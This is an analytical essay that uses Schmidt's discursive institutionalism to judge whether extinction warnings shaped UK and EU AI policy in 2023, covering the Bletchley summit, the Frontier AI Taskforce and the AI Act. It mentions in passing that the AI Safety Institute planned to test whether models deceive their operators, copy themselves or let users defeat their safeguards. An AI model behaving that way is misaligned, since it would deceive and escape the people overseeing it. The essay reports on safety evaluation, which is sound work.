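# Vivien Schmidt's discursive institutionalism as an explanation of AI policy change in the UK and the EU

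## Schmidt's theory of how ideas and discourse change institutions

Discursive institutionalism is an approach in political science that explains why institutions change or stay the same by looking at the ideas people hold and how they argue for them. Vivien Schmidt, a specialist in European politics and professor emerita at Boston University, has developed it since the late 1990s. The term "institution" here covers parliaments and ministries, but also any other settled set of rules that shapes how people act together, such as an electoral system, a pension scheme or a regulator's procedure for approving products.

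Schmidt's approach bears on a dispute over whether warnings that advanced AI could cause human extinction changed AI policy. The warnings circulated widely in the months before the UK's Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 and during the last negotiations over the EU's AI Act, but commercial interests, existing law and outside events might have led governments to adopt much the same policies without them.

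In *Discursive Institutionalism*, Schmidt (2008) argued that three older institutionalisms explain stability well but change badly, because each supposes that people follow a rule of some kind. Rational choice institutionalism treats people as calculating how to get what they want under the incentives that the rules create. Historical institutionalism stresses that early decisions make later departures difficult, so a country tends to go on as it began. Sociological institutionalism holds that people do what their culture regards as appropriate. Schmidt asked how institutions could ever change "if everyone follows rules, once established". Historical institutionalists often point to critical junctures, moments of upheaval when old structures give way, but in her view they leave these junctures unexplained. She proposed to explain both critical junctures and slower changes by what the people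 involved thought and said to one another.

### Ideas and discourse

Schmidt sorts ideas into three levels. A policy is a specific measure, such as the sale of a state-owned firm. A programme underlies the policy and defines the problem to be solved, the goals and the acceptable methods; one of her examples is the monetarism that replaced Keynesian economics in Britain under Margaret Thatcher. A philosophy, the deepest level, is a worldview about matters such as the proper reach of the state, and people seldom dispute it outside a crisis. Philosophies often go unspoken, so researchers have trouble proving that one existed, let alone when another replaced it.

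At every level ideas may be cognitive or normative. Cognitive ideas are about what is the case and what will work, and normative ideas are about what is good or right. A successful programme needs both, because a government has to convince its officials that the programme will work and its citizens that it fits their values, whereas only scientists judge a scientific theory. Success also depends on outside events. Schmidt cites the political scientist John Kingdon, who argues that a government adopts a policy idea only when it coincides with a recognised problem and favourable politics. She also warns that "sometimes good ideas fail and bad ideas succeed", and that researchers learn little about ideas that never reached the agenda because they mostly study those that governments took up.

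Schmidt uses "discourse" to mean both ideas and the process of conveying them, that is, who said what to whom, where and why. Coordinative discourse takes place among the officials, politicians, experts, organised interests and activists who construct a policy. Communicative discourse takes place between political actors and the public, who respond through opposition parties, the press, protest and votes. Politicians can say different things in the two settings. Tony Blair essentially accepted the concept of a European army in talks with other governments, then rejected the word "army" in public after British newspapers raised the alarm. Leaders can also lose control of a debate they started. When Chancellor Helmut Kohl tried to "normalise" ideas about Germany's Nazi past, so many others joined the argument that his opponents' view prevailed.

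In Schmidt's theory, two human abilities connect discourse to institutions. Background ideational abilities allow people to make sense of an institution and act within it without consulting a rulebook. Schmidt draws on the philosopher John Searle, who observed that some facts exist only because people agree on them. Money, for example, has real effects but would cease to be money if nobody honoured it. Foreground discursive abilities allow people to stand back from an institution, criticise it and persuade others to change it, even while they continue to use it. A civil servant relies on the first ability when she steers a bill through parliament, and on the second when she argues that the procedure is absurd. People therefore make and remake the institutions that constrain them.

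Some passing remarks in Schmidt's 2008 article matter for arguments about catastrophe. She notes that speakers mix technical argument with accessible stories and "even doomsday scenarios" to explain the causes of a problem and what to do about it. She accepts that a discourse can succeed by manipulating or lying, though she expects open debate to expose some of this. Vagueness can also help, especially in diplomacy, where governments can agree on words that each interprets differently, as Britain and France did over the European army. Politicians may later feel obliged to act on a position they once accepted, even though their preferences have not changed. Frank Schimmelfennig called this rhetorical entrapment, and Charles de Gaulle's early justifications for European integration trapped French leaders in this way. Such cases are awkward evidence for persuasion, because the government has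 changed its conduct without changing its mind.

### Simple and compound polities

The form of government affects which kind of discourse is more elaborate. In a simple polity, such as Britain or France, a single authority can impose a policy without much consultation, so it has to justify the policy to the public or risk protest and defeat at the next election. Schmidt therefore expects an elaborate communicative discourse and a thinner coordinative one. In a compound polity, such as Germany or Italy, parties, regions and organised interests share power, and a government needs their agreement before it can act. Most of the argument takes place among the negotiators, who then speak to the public in vague terms because a precise account could upset the compromises they made in private.

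The EU is her extreme case, with "the weakest of communicative discourses" and the strongest of coordinative ones, because it has no elected central government and depends on national leaders to speak for it. The United States is an exception among compound polities because both kinds of discourse are strong there, though they often work at cross purposes. Schmidt (2012) points out in *A Curious Constructivism* that every polity has both forms, so these are differences of degree.

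Researchers can also use the distinction to decide when to look for an effect. In *Does Discourse Matter in the Politics of Welfare State Adjustment?*, Schmidt (2002) expects the influence of discourse in a single-authority system to appear after a reform, in whether the public comes to accept it. Where many parties must agree, she expects it to appear during the negotiations, in whether they reach agreement. This account is incomplete for Britain, where a small circle of ministers and advisers can change course before anyone has tried to persuade the public. An indifferent electorate therefore does not show that ideas had no influence within that circle.

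### How to test whether discourse was a cause

People talk about every policy, and Schmidt concedes that most of this talk reinforces the existing state of affairs. If a minister expresses an idea and then makes a decision consistent with it, that alone doesn't show that the idea caused the decision. One way to test the causal claim is process tracing, which means following a decision step by step to see which causes were present and in what order. The researcher tries to establish who held the idea, when it reached people with the power to act, and what those people had planned beforehand.

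Another method is to rule out rival explanations. Schmidt's model for this is Craig Parsons's study of how European integration began. Parsons first showed why interests, inherited paths and cultural norms could not account for the outcome. He then traced how French leaders' ideas became European institutions, which then constrained later French leaders.

In a matched comparison, the researcher chooses cases that are alike in every relevant way except the discourse. Schmidt cites David Art's work on the far right in Germany and Austria. Art found that a long public debate about the Nazi past, along with protest, isolated extreme parties in Germany, while Austria had no debate on that scale and its far right prospered. Researchers can also compare the same country at two different times. In her 2002 study of welfare reform, Schmidt contrasts France under Alain Juppé with France under Lionel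 Jospin, whose government presented competitiveness and fairness as compatible and had more success.

In that study, Schmidt also sets out her most demanding criterion for showing that discourse has a separate influence. She argues that this influence is clearest when a government uses discourse to justify policies that go against what its own supporters see as their interests. Voters' approval is weak evidence of that influence if they already wanted the policy.

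### Thatcher's Britain and New Zealand

Schmidt's best-known paired comparison is between Britain and New Zealand. Both countries ran into economic trouble earlier than most. Both had modest welfare states with universal benefits and a commitment to full employment, and their voters' interests were divided. Under the Westminster model, their governments faced few constraints between elections. Neoliberal ideas gained influence in both countries, and their governments carried out radical market reforms. Schmidt compared what politicians said in speeches, party platforms and public debates with signs of its effect in election results, opinion surveys and expert commentary.

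Thatcher argued at length for her reforms. Her cognitive argument was that markets worked better than the Labour Party's socialism or her own Conservative Party's paternalism. In her normative argument, she appealed to Victorian values and a British tradition of limited government, defended people's right "to be unequal", and distinguished the deserving poor from the undeserving. New Zealand's finance minister, Roger Douglas, made much less of a public case for his reforms. Schmidt wrote in 2008 that he assumed people would come to share his beliefs once the reforms were in place. The British public largely accepted Thatcher's reforms, but New Zealanders did not accept Douglas's.

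In 2008 Schmidt described Britain and New Zealand as a pair of cases in which "all factors are controlled for other than the discourse". But by her own 2002 account, the reforms went further in New Zealand than in Britain, and a public may well reject a harsher programme whatever its leaders say about it. She attributes Thatcher's success in introducing reforms to the British system of government, economic policies that removed the need for union cooperation, a divided opposition and the Falklands War. On this reading, discourse mainly explains why the reforms lasted.

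Comparing policies within Britain may be more telling than comparing countries. Thatcher made similar arguments, under the same constitution, about the economy and about welfare. She gained acceptance for austerity budgets, privatisation and the defeat of the unions, but not for cuts to the National Health Service, from which the middle classes also benefited. Overall social spending and the basic pension survived, although she broke the pension's link with earnings. She did cut housing allowances and social assistance, whose recipients she could portray as undeserving. Surveys suggest that the British became more tolerant of inequality and more willing to stress individual responsibility, without giving up their "socialist" values. Persuasion therefore seems to have worked except where a large group stood to lose something it valued, and an account based on interests predicts that limit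 about as well as Schmidt's does.

### Where are the institutions?

Stephen Bell, a historical institutionalist, doubted that political science needed a fourth school. In 2011 he argued that a flexible historical institutionalism already had room for people who interpret their situation and act on it, and whom institutions shape but do not wholly determine. Schmidt replied the following year. In a passage quoted in the blog post *#AWalkinthepark* (2016), she wrote that discourse is "just one explanatory factor" alongside policy problems, the legacies of earlier policies, preferences and political institutions. She then used Bell's own case study, of the Reserve Bank of Australia and the country's current account deficit, as evidence against his argument. She found his analysis "much more constructivist than it is institutionalist", meaning that it explained events mainly through the officials'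 ideas.

In *Where Are the Institutions?*, Bell (2012) objected that Schmidt reduces institutions to a residue of what people think by calling them a "meaning context" and treating them as background information. He wanted researchers to study how people, ideas and institutions shape one another over time, without giving any of them priority in advance.

Schmidt's concession that discourse is one factor among several answers much of this criticism, but it means the theory no longer implies that discourse will matter in any particular case. Bell's worry also still applies in practice. A voting rule or an existing statute can stop officials from doing something they have never thought of proposing, and a researcher who records only what people said about the law will miss what the law prevented. *Using Post-Structuralism to Explore The Full Impact of Ideas on Politics* (2015) makes a nearly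 opposite complaint, that Schmidt reduces ideas to the contents of individual conscious minds and neglects the ones built into shared practices.

Cahill's 2013 study of neoliberal think tanks in Australia during John Howard's government, which *#AWalkinthepark* also quotes, supports the view that ideas serve as weapons against opponents and as frames that make a policy acceptable. It gives much weaker support to the claim that ideas serve as blueprints, because the think tanks wanted Howard to go further than he did. A speech can therefore show that an idea helped to sell a policy without showing that the idea determined its contents.

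### Interests, ideas and power

Schmidt's view of interests creates a harder problem for her tests. To show that discourse caused a change, a researcher has to rule out that people were simply pursuing their interests, which requires describing those interests separately from the ideas. But in her 2008 article, Schmidt endorses the view that "all interests are ideas". If a technology company's wish for light regulation is itself an idea, then the theory can attribute the result to ideas whether or not the company gets its way, and no outcome could count against it.

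She solves this by separating material conditions from interests. She accepts that a material world exists and that people form their interests in response to it. She also accepts rational choice analysis as a "shortcut" to the responses normally expected from people in a given position. A researcher can write down a firm's revenues, a government's hopes of investment or a party's electoral prospects, work out which policy a narrow calculation would favour, and compare it with what happened. The criterion in the 2002 study can be used in a similar way, provided the researcher establishes how supporters understood their interests before the government began making its case.

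This repair holds only where interests are reasonably clear. Schmidt borrows the political economist Mark Blyth's distinction between risk, where people know what they want and can estimate their chances of getting it, and deeper uncertainty, where they do not know what their interests are. Governments facing a new and fast-moving technology may well be in deeper uncertainty, and the material facts will then be compatible with several policies.

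Schmidt and the political scientist Martin Carstensen later defined ideational power as the capacity to use ideas to influence what others believe to be true or right. They divide it into three kinds. Power through ideas is persuasion. Power over ideas is control of which ideas get a hearing. For example, a regime that controls the media can impose its own account, campaigners can shame a state into conduct it does not believe in, and a closed circle of experts can refuse to listen to others, as in financial regulation, where specialists kept their market-friendly ideas even after the financial crisis. Power in ideas lies in assumptions so familiar that people no longer notice them, or in assumptions that an earlier decision turned into rules, such as the euro's budget rules. Schmidt uses the same division in Boston University's *Vivien Schmidt on Understanding Power Through Ideas and Discourse*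 (2026), an interview in which she speaks of persuasion, exclusion and domination.

The division discourages researchers from assuming that every successful idea won by persuasion. It is still difficult to separate the influence of ideas from that of interests, because power over ideas usually rests on office, money or access to the media, which an interest-based explanation would also cite. Researchers therefore need evidence of whether opponents changed their minds or merely lost their say in the decision.

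Schmidt still presents her approach as an addition to the older institutionalisms. Schmidt (2026), in *The Power of Ideas and Discourse in Political Analysis*, brings together a quarter-century of this work and argues for a plurality of methods because political reality is too complex for one perspective. She told Boston University that she does not want scholars to abandon the older institutionalisms, but that these cannot explain the dynamics of change unless researchers also study ideas and discourse. She declined to rank the forms that ideas take, since politicians combine them. Ronald Reagan, for example, combined the claim that the state was the problem with the image of the "welfare queen". She also mentioned a populist reply to climate campaigners, that some people fear for the end of the world while others fear for the end of the month.

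### Competing narratives about AI

AI politics involves a similar dispute over which danger comes first. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three narratives by analysing one representative text for each. They used Sheila Jasanoff's concept of "sociotechnical imaginaries", collective visions of the future that technology could bring, rather than Schmidt's framework. The existential-risk narrative presents advanced AI as a possible cause of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Its text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would disempower or destroy humanity, and which wants an international halt or strict limits. The accelerationist narrative, in a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, treats technological growth as the source of everything good and regulation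 as an obstacle to it. The present-harms narrative, which Oldenburg and Papyshev call critical AI scholarship and illustrate with the Distributed AI Research Institute, puts surveillance, exploited labour and racial bias first, and defends the right of affected communities to refuse harmful systems. In Schmidt's terms, each narrative supplies a programme because it defines the problem and so narrows the range of sensible remedies. Comparing three manifestos can show how the narratives differ but not which of them reached ministers and legislators, although Oldenburg and Papyshev credit the present-harms narrative with having informed the AI Act.

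## The UK in 2023: from light-touch regulation to the Bletchley Park summit

British ministers were already discussing existential risk from AI when the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published the best-known warning about it on 30 May 2023. The one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Eight days later Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, announced a global summit on AI safety. Much of the policy predated the statement, although the timing suggests that the statement led to the summit.

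### Before the extinction statement

From 2016, British ministers preferred to regulate AI lightly and leave it to existing regulators, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy. In 2018 a House of Lords committee dismissed talk of superintelligence and called the real risks "far more mundane, yet still pressing". The same committee proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI, so the idea of Britain as host began with people who played down the danger of extinction.

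Sunak's government restated the light-touch policy on 29 March 2023 in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including safety and fairness, without new legal powers. Ministers expected to later require regulators by law to consider the principles, unless experience showed this was unnecessary. They thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Yet they also wanted a central team to monitor unlikely but severe dangers, including "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence". The only correction the government listed for the white paper, in July, reworded consultation questions, so the passage on existential risks appears to date from March. Officials therefore knew of the existential-risk narrative and had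 given it a small place in a programme concerned mainly with growth, public trust and businesses' confusion over overlapping rules.

The Foundation Model Taskforce also came before the extinction statement. Ministers announced it in March and gave it £100 million on 24 April. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, its purpose was to secure "sovereign" national capability and spread the use of foundation models through the economy. The government planned to spend the money on infrastructure and procurement, and expected the first pilots in public services within six months. From the start, ministers also wanted Britain to be a "global standard bearer" for safety, but their emphasis was on adoption.

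On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to the joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Silicon UK, in *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI*, called this the prime minister's first public acknowledgement of such a threat. Ritchie and colleagues write that the executives argued that month for a British-led summit on governing AI. G7 leaders had also agreed to seek a shared approach when they met in Hiroshima in May.

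The statement of 30 May cannot have caused any of this, but the wider existential-risk narrative might have, because it had been circulating for months. In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

### From the statement to the summit

The statement was meant to make the subject easier to raise. According to its preamble, which DW reported in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had just left Google, and the three executives who had met Sunak six days earlier. Sunak shared the statement online and said the government was "looking very carefully at this". In remarks that STV News carried in *Sunak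 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he sought to reassure the public by pointing to his meeting with the companies.

The UK government announced the summit on 7 June. *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cited the experts' extinction statement of the previous week, the G7 discussions and the Downing Street meeting. It also made an economic case, noting that 50,000 people worked in British AI, that OpenAI and Anthropic had new offices in London, and that the American firm Palantir had decided to base its European AI development in the UK. The extinction statement gave Sunak a public reason for the summit and may have hastened the announcement. It is less likely to have given him the idea, though only a record of when he decided could settle the matter.

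The clearest change was in the taskforce. On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair. Hogarth had signed the pause letter and had written of artificial general intelligence that "we are not powerless to slow down this race". The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research before the summit a key focus of his work, whereas the April announcement had focused on procurement and adoption. Ministers changed the taskforce's priorities within eight weeks but kept its budget. The change came after both the meeting with the executives and the extinction statement, so we can't tell from its timing which mattered more.

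### How "frontier AI" set the agenda

When Hogarth arrived at the technology department, it had one researcher with experience of frontier AI. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) took its new name and published its first progress report on 7 September, by which time its researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience in the field. Some came from DeepMind and Microsoft, and others from safety organisations, including the Center for AI Safety. Yarin Gal of Oxford became research director. David Krueger of Cambridge, who works on AI alignment (making systems pursue the goals people intend), helped to plan the research.

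The advisory board began with seven members. Two were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had run an alignment team at OpenAI. Three held national security posts, including the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The others were Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. None of the seven represented workers or consumers, or came from an organisation concerned with discrimination.

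The taskforce also enlisted the Center for AI Safety to help it reach scientists before the summit. People who believed in extreme risks therefore had access to the officials preparing the agenda, which is one thing process tracing has to establish. But their appointments came after Sunak announced the summit, so the appointments are better evidence of influence over its content than over the decision to hold it.

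Officials fixed that content largely by defining "frontier AI" as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most capable of the day. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, they chose to focus on misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. The scope included a few specialised systems with dangerous capabilities. It excluded misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation, which officials described as serious problems that existing international bodies and the white paper's domestic programme were better placed to address. Officials also limited attendance to about 100 people.

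The official reason was to avoid duplication, which is plausible because several international bodies were working on the excluded subjects. The choice still determined which dangers heads of government would discuss together. Schmidt and Carstensen would call this power over ideas, which people can exercise without intending to silence anyone.

Ulnicane (2024), in *Governance fix*, examined the summit alongside the G7's Hiroshima process and reports by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). She drew on research about policy framing (how people define a problem) and responsible technology governance rather than on Schmidt's theory. She found that these initiatives mostly treated generative AI as a matter of managing risk, neglected the purpose of innovation, and gave the public a limited role, a narrow, technocratic approach she calls a "governance fix". Her comparison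 is also a reason not to give the extinction statement too much credit, because the G7 and the OECD framed the problem in terms of risk too. Framing analysis can show that governments shared a definition of the problem, but tracing its source requires other evidence.

### What the Bletchley Declaration left open

Two weeks before the summit, Sunak was pressing other countries to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023). On 1 November, 28 countries and the EU agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which acknowledges a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". It still refers to loss of control, but in milder language, as "unintended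 issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

The signatories also restored much of what British officials had left out of the summit's scope. They listed human rights, fairness, privacy, bias and deceptive content, called them all "critically important", and added the needs of developing countries. The Declaration is therefore broader than the summit's agenda, but it is weaker on the subject Sunak had most wanted other governments to recognise.

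The Bletchley Declaration's commitments are loose. Governments resolved to understand the risks and "as appropriate act", and they stated twice that their approaches could vary with national circumstances and legal frameworks. Countries with very different plans could therefore sign without changing course. President Biden had just ordered American developers of the most advanced systems to report their training runs and safety tests. The EU was negotiating a binding AI Act, and Britain did not want to legislate yet. China attended despite objections from some Conservatives, because Sunak's team thought an agreement would mean much less without it.

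This looks like Schmidt's point that vague words help governments to agree, but that is an inference from the wording. To show that vagueness secured a signature, a researcher would need drafts or negotiators' accounts in which a government rejected firmer wording. The signatures are also poor evidence that anyone changed their mind about extinction. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) reported that the United States was unwilling to cede much leadership to Britain, and the United States set up its own safety institute at the same time as Britain's.

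### Sunak's October speech in Schmidt's terms

Sunak made his fullest public case at the Royal Society on 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He quoted the extinction statement, then said that this was not a risk to lose sleep over and that some experts thought it would never happen. The table sorts his main arguments by Schmidt's three levels and by whether they are cognitive or normative. The sorting is an interpretation rather than a published finding, and some arguments could go in more than one place.

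| Level | Cognitive ideas | Normative ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: an AI Safety Institute that tests new models | Developers do not always know what their models could do, and only governments can properly assess risks to national security | Companies should not be the only judges of their own products |
| Programme: understand the risks before making laws | AI might help people build weapons or, in the most extreme case, escape human control; nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet understand | Leaders must act on grave risks even when these are uncertain, and must be honest about them |
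| Philosophy: technological progress under a protective state | AI will transform life as electricity did, and higher productivity is the only lasting source of growth | The state should presume in favour of innovation, keep people safe and leave their children better off |

The government's philosophy had barely changed since the March white paper. Ministers had also warned against rushing to legislate then, and Sunak now called the presumption in favour of innovation "a point of principle". This philosophy was explicit, although Schmidt notes that philosophies often go unspoken.

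The programme changed more. In March the main problem was that businesses and the public lacked confidence in a patchwork of rules, while in October it was that only the developers were testing the most powerful models. The extinction statement was part of this new programme, as the gravest reason for wanting to know more about the models. But Sunak could have made the case for testing from biological weapons and cyber attacks alone, and he mentioned those first. An argument for government testing had also circulated among officials before he made it publicly. The taskforce warned in September of AI companies "marking their own homework", and Sunak later used the same phrase. The expression is common in Britain, so the match is only suggestive, though the reasoning was the same.

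Sunak also presented safety and growth as compatible, arguing that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment. Jospin had made a similar argument about fairness and competitiveness in France. Politicians who argue this way do not have to ask anyone to give anything up.

### A new institute and no new law

The taskforce gained a permanent successor at the summit, the AI Safety Institute. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), its mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. It planned to test whether models could help criminals or hostile states, deceive their operators or copy themselves, and how easily users could defeat their safeguards. Its agenda was broader than the summit's because it also planned to study bias, privacy and effects on democracy, which the summit's organisers had placed outside their main focus.

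Governments and companies agreed to work together on testing models. Countries also agreed to hold further summits and to support a scientific report on the risks, with Bengio as chair. These agreements made frontier risks a regular subject of diplomacy and gave the British state a staff of specialists working on them.

The law did not change. The institute was not a regulator, companies shared information with it voluntarily, and it took no responsibility for their decisions to release models. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, called for binding requirements and mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" who warned of threats to the nation's way of life but declined to legislate.

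The case that discourse explains the policy change is weak by Schmidt's most demanding criterion, that a government acts against its own supporters' perceived interests. Sunak reused money he had already committed, and leading AI companies welcomed the summit. He also sought an international role for Britain outside the EU. A government concerned only with growth and prestige might have done much the same, although it would have had less reason to turn a taskforce for adopting AI into one that tested AI for dangers.

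### Did companies use extinction risk to avoid regulation?

Some critics attribute the events of 2023 to commercial interests, arguing that AI companies drew attention to a remote catastrophe so that governments would leave existing products alone. In *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the industry, argues that the focus on existential risk often overshadowed the material harms of corporate AI and diverted attention from enforcing existing law. It points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress that regulation was "essential" and was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later.

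The companies certainly had access. Their leaders discussed existential threats with Sunak and urged a British-led summit before the extinction statement appeared. Two of them, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, then praised the plan in the government's announcement.

Critics also distrusted the word "frontier". OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft formed the Frontier Model Forum in July, and the taskforce adopted the term in September. Infosecurity Magazine, in *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, reported the complaint that the companies were using the term to postpone rules on generative AI. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called it "an undefinable moving-target term" that excluded existing models. His objection fits the companies' definition, which covered only models more capable than the most advanced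 existing ones. The British definition also included models that match those, and officials were already writing about "frontier" systems in June, before the Forum existed. Some researchers used the term to argue for regulation. Anderljung, who co-wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow*, was the lead author of a 2023 paper on how governments could regulate frontier models.

The main difficulty for this account is that ministers had already decided against early legislation when they published the white paper in March, and reported strong support from industry for that choice. Companies therefore did not need warnings about extinction to avoid a law. Such warnings also increased the pressure for legislation. The Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the pause letter when he argued that companies should have to show their systems were safe, and Kyle used Sunak's own warnings to demand binding rules.

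On the day of his Royal Society speech, Sunak gave two reasons for restraint. Britain had done well by encouraging innovation, he said in remarks quoted in City AM's *Rishi Sunak*, and it was "hard to regulate something if you don't fully understand it". The first reason closely matches the white paper, which suggests that he believed it before the executives came to Downing Street. Business may still have influenced the decision not to legislate, since companies had been asking for flexibility in ordinary consultations for some time. The warnings about extinction may have shaped the decision to test.

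Some critics are also suspicious of philanthropists who fund work on extreme risks. Grants can show who had the resources to make an argument, but a funder who fears human extinction has no obvious motive to prevent regulation.

Private records would be the best evidence for choosing between the two explanations. If executives warned of extinction in public but privately asked ministers to drop a planned bill, the interest-based explanation would be much stronger. If ministers had no such plan, and officials came to support testing after experts showed them what the models could do, persuasion would be the better explanation. Another test is how the companies responded to costly rules. Altman's later lobbying counts against his sincerity, but it concerns one company and came after the British decisions of 2023.

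### A small circle in a simple polity

Schmidt expects British governments to direct their arguments mainly at the public, but in 2023 the arguments that mattered most took place among the prime minister, his advisers, a few company heads and some specialists in AI safety and national security. Members of the public could question Clifford and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, on social media and watch the opening speeches online. By the time Sunak addressed the public at length, he had committed the money, chosen the taskforce's chair and called the summit. He promised "peace of mind" three times in that speech, trying to reassure people about decisions he had largely made.

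The small circle of advisers is partly consistent with Schmidt's theory, which expects thin coordination. The theory is less useful for identifying where ideas had their effect. Schmidt would look for that effect in public acceptance after a reform, but these measures needed no legislation and required almost nothing of voters, so acceptance would reveal little. Persuasion more likely happened inside the government between April and September, when the taskforce shifted its focus from adoption to safety.

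Sunak could act alone at home, but abroad he needed the agreement of 27 other countries and the EU. The guarded wording of the Bletchley Declaration resembles the public language Schmidt expects from compound polities.

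## The EU: extinction warnings and the AI Act

Researchers had applied Schmidt's theory to the EU's AI policy before the AI Act became law. In *Discursive framing and organizational venues*, af Malmborg and Trondal (2021) combined discursive institutionalism with organisation theory to ask whether the European Commission, the EU's executive, had coordinated the Nordic countries' AI strategies through how it framed AI. The Commission could not dictate national AI strategies, and Norway and Iceland are not EU members.

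The researchers analysed policy documents they found through systematic web searches and interviewed people with inside knowledge of the policies. Polcumpally (2023), in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports that the documents came from Norway, Sweden, Finland, Iceland and Denmark, and that the researchers used text-coding software to map recurring themes. They tested two hypotheses. One was that EU ideas would lead national policymakers to adopt similar policies. The other was that adoption would increase with a government's organisational capacity, roughly the expertise and administrative structures it can draw on.

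The evidence suggested that both the Commission's ideas and organisational capacity mattered. From 2018, Nordic documents began to refer to EU frameworks and repeat the Commission's main arguments. But some countries adopted much more of this discourse than others, which af Malmborg and Trondal attribute to differences in organisational capacity. The Commission had offered every government the same ideas, so ideas alone could not explain the variation. Many Nordic initiatives also began outside government, and private companies largely shaped Finland's policy.

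The study shows that Commission language can spread through national administrations even when it is not legally binding. But shared vocabulary is weak evidence of persuasion, because a ministry with few specialists may copy the Commission's wording just to save work. The study also predates the extinction warnings of 2023.

### General-purpose AI enters the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. A system for screening job applicants would face strict duties, but a spam filter would not. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) traces how this changed. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 pause letter, and helped shape the rules, so he has a stake in presenting them as a success.

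According to Uuk, the institute and others warned in August 2021 that the proposal did not address models with many possible uses. That November, Slovenia suggested that such systems might need separate treatment. It was then chairing the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. France pursued the idea when it held the chair in 2022. By the time the Council agreed its position that December, governments had accepted that providers of general-purpose systems should have some duties. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only days before, too late to have put the subject on the Council's agenda.

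An organisation that fears human extinction was therefore among the first to point out the gap. But according to Uuk, it made the legal argument that these models spanned the categories the Act relied on. A government could accept this argument without having any view on extinction.

ChatGPT made regulating general-purpose AI urgent. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the European Parliament's text of 14 June 2023 as the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI. Parliament defined foundation models separately, gave their providers specific duties, and put more emphasis on fundamental rights than the Commission had. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, explained that the aim was to deal with problems along the whole supply chain, so that a developer would, for example, check its model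 for language bias before other companies built products on it.

Parliament voted two weeks after the extinction statement, but its committees had approved rules for foundation models on 11 May, nearly three weeks before the statement. The statement therefore came too late to influence the committees, although the pause letter could have done so.

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction statement in her State of the Union address on 13 September. She called for quick adoption of the Act and proposed an international panel on AI like the one on climate change. The Commission had used alarming language before. *EU's Artificial intelligence policy* (af Malmborg, 2021) cites research by Claudio Radaelli and colleagues that found "doomsday scenarios" in its impact assessments. By September both the Council and Parliament had adopted positions on general-purpose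 AI, so the speech cannot explain why they were negotiating about it and at most made the subject more awkward to drop.

Two months later France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken the rules. In a joint paper they proposed regulating uses of AI instead of the models, and leaving foundation models to codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany had young companies building such models. Gstrein and colleagues also list Spain among the governments that challenged Parliament's approach that autumn. Von der Leyen's warning had evidently not persuaded the EU's three largest economies to regulate the models directly.

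Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source developers would have fewer duties, and only providers of the most capable models would have heavier ones. Providers could use a code of practice to show compliance. Parliament secured binding duties for providers, while the governments that had resisted got light rules for most models and a code for working out the details. This looks like a bargain, but only the negotiators' records could show whether anyone also changed their mind.

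### Systemic risk and the 10^25 threshold

The heavier duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a large-scale effect of the most advanced capabilities on the EU market, health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The effect must also be able to spread as other companies build on a model. Providers must assess these risks, test their models against deliberate attack, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

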